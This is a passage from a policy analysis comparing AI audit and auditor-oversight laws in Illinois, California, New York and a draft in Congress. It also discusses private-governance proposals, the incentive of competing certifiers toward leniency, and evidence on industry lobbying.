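AB 1405 applies to anyone who sells audits of the internal controls AI companies need to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these auditors must register starting in 2029. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Illinois, by contrast, can fine the developer but has no specific penalty for a careless auditor.

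Registration could be expensive for auditors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a small research group.

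### New York and the draft in Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require an annual outside audit.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for discussion in Congress. It combines what Illinois and California have done separately. The federal testing centre, CAISI, would license verification organisations, and every large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year. Auditors would get unredacted records and access to staff. The draft has no legal force, but it shows what a more complete system might contain.

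| | Illinois | California | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, annually from 2028 | No | Yes, twice a year |
| Who approves auditors? | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | CAISI |
| Who hires the auditor? | The developer | The assessed company, if it wants one | The developer |
| What would outsiders learn? | A summary and redacted report on each developer | Registered auditors' details | Combined findings |
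| Main sanction | Fines on developers of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Removal of auditors | Referral to the US attorney general; loss of an auditor's licence |

CAISI would be a vulnerable licensing body because its leaders changed in rapid succession in 2026 and it belongs to the department that ordered Fable 5's withdrawal. But it would at least receive the audit results, and it could discipline an auditor that kept overlooking problems.

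Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal law instead of the state's own requirements, but only if the federal law requires substantially equivalent audits. Congress could still override the state law altogether.

### The theory behind private oversight

These laws draw on the idea that private bodies can oversee AI under public supervision. Dean Ball developed one version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote as a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that later sponsored SB 813. He argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly.

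Under Ball's proposal, a developer could volunteer for oversight by a government-authorised private body. The body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from claims for damages when customers misuse its models. Several bodies could operate at once, with different standards, methods and prices. Ball sees this as an advantage because nobody yet knows which approach works best.

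In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a related system called regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, whereas participation would be voluntary under Ball's system.

Legal protection gives developers a strong reason to join a voluntary system, but it also weakens the pressure that lawsuits put on them to be careful. This may be a reasonable trade if certification is demanding, but if it is easy to get, people harmed by a model lose some of their legal rights for little extra safety.

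### How competition can reward leniency

Suppose two licensed bodies each certify two developers and charge each developer $5 million a year, so each body earns $10 million a year. A certificate from either body gives the same legal protection.

1. One body quietly drops a costly requirement.
2. The other two developers move to it, and its income rises to $20 million.
3. The next year, the second body drops the requirement too and wins its clients back.
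4. Both bodies earn $10 million again, but the standard is lower, and either can gain by lowering it further.

The threat of losing its licence can stop a body from dropping the requirement. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the body's future income is worth 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $90 million. It would gain $10 million by dropping the requirement, so about an 11% chance of losing the licence is enough to deter it.

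That calculation assumes that fees stay the same. Suppose the requirement costs each developer $100 million and the lenient body raises its fee to $35 million. Each developer still saves $70 million, and the body earns $140 million from all four, $130 million more than before. Even certain revocation would not deter the body, because its licence is worth only $90 million. A government would have to limit the fees or penalise the developers too.

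Competition does not always lower standards. A developer may pay more for a strict certificate if insurers, customers or courts can distinguish it from a lenient one. Telling them apart is difficult when the evidence is confidential.

To deal with the danger, Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw licences from regulators that miss its targets, which works only if officials can measure the outcomes. Ball would have the government oversee the private bodies. The 2025 draft of SB 813 closely resembled his proposal. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved each body for three years at a time and set rules on conflicts of interest. Each body would have had to withdraw certificates from models that fell short.

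The final SB 813 keeps the power to suspend an auditor, and its rule about market rates makes it harder for auditors to charge high fees for leniency. Since an audit is not decisive in court, a judge can give less weight to a careless one, which gives developers some reason to hire an auditor whom judges will trust. Illinois has no auditor's licence to revoke, and its main protection is publicity. Audit reports must name the people involved and describe their methods, although the developer may be able to redact some of this.

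### What policy experts say about industry influence

Private overseers are only one possible route for industry influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The sample included two current or former congressional staffers, five academics or researchers, six people from American civil society and four people from Europe and Britain. The interviewer presented a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

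| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: taking part directly in policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing the researchers whom officials rely on | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

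Most interviewees worried that industry would obtain weak regulation or none at all. Fewer shared Stigler's concern about strict rules that protect established firms. Most also thought American AI policy had not yet been captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

The study is a useful guide to where to look for influence, but it cannot measure the effect of that influence. The figures show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it or succeeded. The sample of seventeen is small, though the researchers note that few people work in the field. They approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the results lack the developers' own explanation. The table may also have prompted interviewees to mention channels they would not otherwise have thought of.

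The experts also disagreed about what regulation should achieve, naming 14 different goals, which makes Carpenter and Moss's test hard to apply.

The public record of the audit bills mostly shows advocacy, such as letters and testimony. Agenda-setting leaves fewer traces, but the experts mentioned it slightly more often. For example, the idea of licensed private regulators came partly from an Anthropic co-founder, years before Congress considered a version of it. This history helps explain why the idea was available when legislators wanted an alternative to a new regulator, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

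### What changed between drafts

Illinois's bill changed considerably in May 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, contained a simpler audit provision than the final Act.

| Subject | Amendment of 11 May | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's independence | No specific rules | No financial interest on either side; no payment by result |
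| Failures to report | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations, with the reasons for them |
| Copy available to the state | Redacted only where federal law requires | Redacted to protect trade secrets, security and public safety |

Some of these changes favoured developers, who gained a year while the state lost its right to an almost complete report. But the same revision improved the rules on auditors' independence and competence, so it was not simply a concession to industry.

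Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* says that the later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. The local radio station's article does not say who wanted which change. Anthropic had an obvious interest in protecting its secrets, but the agency might also have wanted to keep sensitive material safe, so this evidence is not enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's test.

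California's SB 813 lost more of its content, including a provision that favoured developers. The 2025 draft would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a commission that would write minimum standards for AI audits and stricter ones for companies that wanted to show they did better.

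TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to adding another set of state standards alongside proposals in Ohio and Connecticut, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every use of AI, and opposed the bill unless it was amended. The final law has no commission and does not require the state to write either set of standards. Instead, working groups will advise the agency, and must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

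The trade associations had reason to be pleased with this result, but they may not have caused it. The committee itself had suggested working groups because it shared some of the doubts about the commission's capacity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared in the committee's lists of supporters and opponents.

AB 1405 also became weaker in one respect. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids job negotiations only during the audit, and adds a general ban on relationships likely to impair independence, which may still exclude recent employees. But an auditor could apparently accept a job with the company the day after signing the report, whereas a senior bank examiner would have to wait a year.

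### Why large developers supported the Illinois law

Both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315. The Act's revenue threshold makes it unlikely that they wanted to burden smaller competitors, as Stigler's theory suggests they might. A start-up with revenue of $50 million does not need an audit, however powerful its models. A company that has just passed $500 million would feel the cost more than OpenAI, but could probably afford it.

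The companies may also be sincerely concerned about safety. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it expected third-party testing to be legally required eventually. By June 2026 it was asking for much more than Illinois had passed. It wanted evaluators to be able to comment publicly on redactions, and it wanted governments to consider licensing evaluators and arranging pooled funding for them. Amodei also called for a power to block the release of unsafe models. A company that wanted only weak rules would be taking a risk, since legislators might adopt these proposals, though the risk is small if the company expects them not to.

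A more cynical explanation is that the companies chose the mildest rule they thought they could get. The Illinois audit checks compliance with frameworks the companies write themselves, and the fines are small. But having no law would have been milder still, and opposing the bill might have achieved that. This explanation is therefore most plausible if the companies expected some regulation anyway and thought Illinois could become a model for other states or Congress.

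A company may want its competitors audited because it thinks they are dangerous, and also want to keep its own secrets from state officials. The published evidence is compatible with both sincere concern and self-interest.

The companies' choices when those motives conflict would be better evidence. If a developer lobbied for audits of much smaller companies, that would strengthen the case that it wanted a barrier to competition. If it accepted having to give the state unredacted reports, or fines large enough to affect its decisions, that would suggest real concern about safety. If it supported a bill only after legislators removed these provisions, the cynical explanation would be more plausible. It would also matter whether a trade association had opposed the same provisions on the company's behalf.

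Lobbying disclosures can only partly answer these questions. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. Such figures measure how much companies lobby, but not what they ask for. Legislatures could require anyone who proposes wording for an AI bill to submit it in writing, and could publish it with the organisation's name before the vote. Readers could then compare each request with the next draft, as campaigners did with the leaked lobbying papers on the EU's Code of Practice.
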